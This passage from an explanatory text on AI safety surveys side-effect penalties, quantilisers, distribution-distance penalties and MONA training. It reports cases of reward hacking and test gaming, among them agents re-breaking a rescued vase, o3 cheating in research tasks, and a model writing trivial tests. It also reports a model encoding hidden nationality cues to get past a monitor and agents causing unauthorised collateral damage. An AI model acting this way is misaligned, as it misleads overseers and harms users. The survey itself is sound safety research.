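A side-effect penalty reduces the score of any plan that changes the world too much, whether or not anyone foresaw the change. The hard part is defining "too much" without listing everything the plan shouldn't disturb.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many situations an action puts out of reach. Let s be the situation after the action and s′ a baseline, such as the situation if the agent had done nothing. R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can easily get from s to situation x, and 0 if it never can. The *relative reachability* penalty is then

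(1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0),

summed over all N possible situations x. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus β times this penalty, where β sets the strength. An agent asked for an omelette can still break eggs if the reward is large enough, but it has a reason to walk around a vase.

In one test world, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 situations are reachable from the baseline. The agent can still reach 95 of them with the box at the side, but only 40 with the box in the corner. The penalty is the fraction it can no longer reach, 0.05 or 0.60, multiplied by a weight β. With β = 10, the agent loses 0.5 points on the longer route and 6 on the shorter one. If each move also loses 1 point, the longer route scores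 higher as long as it adds no more than five moves.

A cruder penalty checks only whether the agent can return exactly to the baseline, so it is at its maximum for both routes. In the tests, agents with that penalty pushed the box into the corner and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

The choice of baseline can also create odd behaviour. In one test world, a customer is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. In another world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the vase would have broken, so some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoided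 both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and counting the later consequences of both.

*Attainable utility preservation* is a related method that uses objectives in place of situations. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent the adjusted reward

R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

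Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, and Qᵢ is the best total the agent could then expect on some other objective i. The other objectives can be largely arbitrary. Breaking a machine makes it harder to do anything that needs it, so the agent is penalized for the damage even if its designers never mentioned machines.

Turner and colleagues tested this in SafeLife, a game based on the Game of Life. In the hardest of four tasks, the agent earned points for creating grey cells in marked areas while other cells appeared at random. Its ordinary reward did not depend on sparing the fragile green patterns nearby. They measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The agent with the penalty earned 111 percent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 percent of the side effects. It used only one extra objective,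 which a neural network had produced after random exploration.

In the other three tasks, side effects were about 28, 63 and 75 percent of the ordinary agent's. In the 63 percent case, the agent also earned less reward. When Turner and colleagues made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving.

These penalties treat doing nothing as the standard of good behaviour, and some famous exploits amount to doing nothing. Yudkowsky concedes that not every odd solution has an extreme causal impact, so an impact penalty cannot block them all. Relative reachability would not penalise the pause in Tetris, because the program could resume the game. It would penalise GenProg's deletion of the answer files, unless someone had kept a copy.

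### Side effects in office software

Researchers mostly studied side effects in language-model agents by testing finished systems, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one such test of 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks. "Collateral damage", meaning changes that the user did not authorise, occurred in 15.2 percent of all runs. It also occurred in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, where checking only whether the task was done would have missed it. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest, but the rate still averaged 8.4 percent on unambiguous tasks that contained a trap.

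Authorization is a different standard from reachability. An agent that sends an unwanted email might exceed its authority while leaving nearly every future option open, whereas an agent that deletes 10,000 files on request makes a large change with permission.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do one another favours that can break an absent team's work. A penalty for harming that team cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, and the share of requests that agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. If both figures cover the same requests, harmful favours fell from about 34 to 17 in every 100 requests. Refusals can account for at most 7 of the 17 harmful favours avoided, so the agents must also have found safer ways to help.

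Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, deal with the problem of how strong to make the penalty. Several overseers, such as smaller language models, score each action that an agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a safe default action, and the agent maximises its own score minus λ times the penalty. After each action, the system updates λ by the rule

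new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate that people will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05, one violation raises λ by 0.95η and one safe action lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes 19 safe actions to undo the effect of one violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate then stays at or below α, as long as a high enough λ makes the agent fall back on an action that is actually safe. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, violation rates closely matched the targets. In the coding tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them.

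This is useful for frequent, modest harms that someone notices soon. It is much less useful for extreme effects, because the guarantee covers how often violations happen, and no single loss can count for more than 1. A deleted database and a misplaced file could both count as one violation.

### Staying close to a reference distribution

Another approach is to limit how far a system can depart from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* takes a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might choose, and ranks the actions by score. It then picks at random from the best fraction q instead of always taking the top action. With q = 0.1, for example, it chooses from the top 10 percent (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

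Suppose the reference distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely plans, and the top scorer is an exploit. A maximiser always picks the exploit. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it picks the exploit 1 percent of the time. Picking at random from all 1,000 plans would select it 0.1 percent of the time.

A quantiliser can therefore make a plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the reference distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as

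Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

where D(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of action a in the reference distribution and under the quantiliser. If no action has a negative cost, multiplying both sides by the cost of each action and adding them up gives

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the reference distribution.

If the exploit does 1,000 units of damage and the other plans do none, the expected damage is 1 unit for the reference distribution, 10 for the quantiliser and 1,000 for the maximiser. The quantiliser limits the expected damage even if nobody knows which plan is the exploit, or that there is one.

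The protection weakens quickly if the exploit is common in the reference distribution. With q = 0.1 and exploits that outscore everything else:

| Share of exploits in the reference distribution | Chance that the quantiliser picks one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 percent or more | 100 percent |

METR found that o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of research tasks. If developers used that behaviour as their reference distribution, and cheating always scored highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would cheat every time. Random search can also be a bad reference distribution, since many random edits to a program make it do less.

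MIRI adds that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The bound can compound when a system quantilises each step separately. With q = 0.1, each step of an exploit can become 10 times as likely, so an exploit that needs three unusual steps can become 10³ = 1,000 times as likely.

Carey tested quantilisers on three computer games, using recordings of human play as the reference distribution. In one, a simulated pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the score in all three games, and the quantilisers did better by the designer's standard. But only the quantiliser with q = 0.01 in a hopping game clearly beat simply imitating the human players, and in the other two games the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. So the evidence that quantilisers prevent gaming is better than the evidence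 that they improve much on imitation.

Chatbot developers use related methods, such as generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so with N = 10 and the same 1,000 plans, the chance of picking the exploit is again about 1 percent. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that are untypical of the model, because the scores are least reliable for those answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that results fall further short of the ideal as errors in the score grow and the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks.

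### Ordinary actions and unusual situations

A system can take ordinary-looking actions and still reach a very unusual state. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from the diabetes simulation that Pan and colleagues had used. A controller gave only slightly less insulin than usual at each step, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

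Laidlaw and colleagues compare a policy optimised for a proxy with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, by how often each reaches each combination of situation and action. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true objective under the base policy (r > 0). Reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy does worse on the true objective than the base policy. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while people drive normally, but it stops being one when cars park on the ramp.

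They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured in standard deviations above the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from it. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 1.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. If χ² = 4, the lower bound is 1.25 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.25, so the true gain may be negative.

The χ² measure is very sensitive to rare situations. If the base policy spends a thousandth of its time in some situation and the new policy spends half its time there, χ² is about 250. KL divergence, the measure chatbot developers usually use, is only about 3.

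In the experiments, agents trained on the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy, while agents that also had to keep χ² low did better than it. Higher numbers are better here, and the traffic and blood sugar scores are in thousands:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
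| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

In the blood sugar and pandemic tasks, penalising only unusual actions gave no clear improvement over the base policy. Even with the better penalty, the pandemic result was modest, since an agent trained directly on the true objective scored −2.65. The figures are a best case, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that did best on the true objective, which a designer usually can't measure.

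All of these methods treat ordinary behaviour as acceptable. The health algorithm measured medical need by cost, which was already common, so a system that stayed close to standard practice would probably have done the same.

### Steps that a supervisor can foresee

A supervisor could also approve or reject each step before seeing how it turns out. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method based on this idea. They point out that patching works only if someone can detect the bad behaviour, and detection gets harder as systems find strategies people don't understand.

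Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards a step only for its immediate result plus a supervisor's estimate of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the supervisor in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests and another when its program passed them. As an invented example, suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point for correctness, but the program then earns 1 point on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training favours the easy tests because it compares the totals, 2 and 1.6. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for correctness, which is 1 in both cases, so the model gains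 nothing by writing easier tests.

The experiment confirmed this. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, and its programs scored well on them but badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. The data were rigged so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a narrow gap between income and expenses as a strength for a Welsh applicant and as a concern for an otherwise identical English applicant. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend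 on nationality.

The monitor may have had little to do with the hidden code, even though the code looks like a way around it. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality.

The supervisor's approval has to be a forecast, made without seeing the outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a second, fixed model read the summary, the hidden code came back, because summaries containing it led to better loan decisions. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

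MONA's drawback is that it discards good surprises along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with it, since experts at first took the move for a mistake. The same would presumably apply to Thompson's circuit, whose intermediate stages looked absurd to a digital designer. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where the harm from a bad surprise is still limited, and suggest better monitoring first.

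Supervisors have less need to understand a system's steps in advance when they can trust the final score. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so AlphaGo's designers did not need to understand each move before it was played. Similarly, a mathematician can check a finished proof however strange the route to it was. Foresight matters more in work like reviewing loans, where a good score can hide a bad decision.
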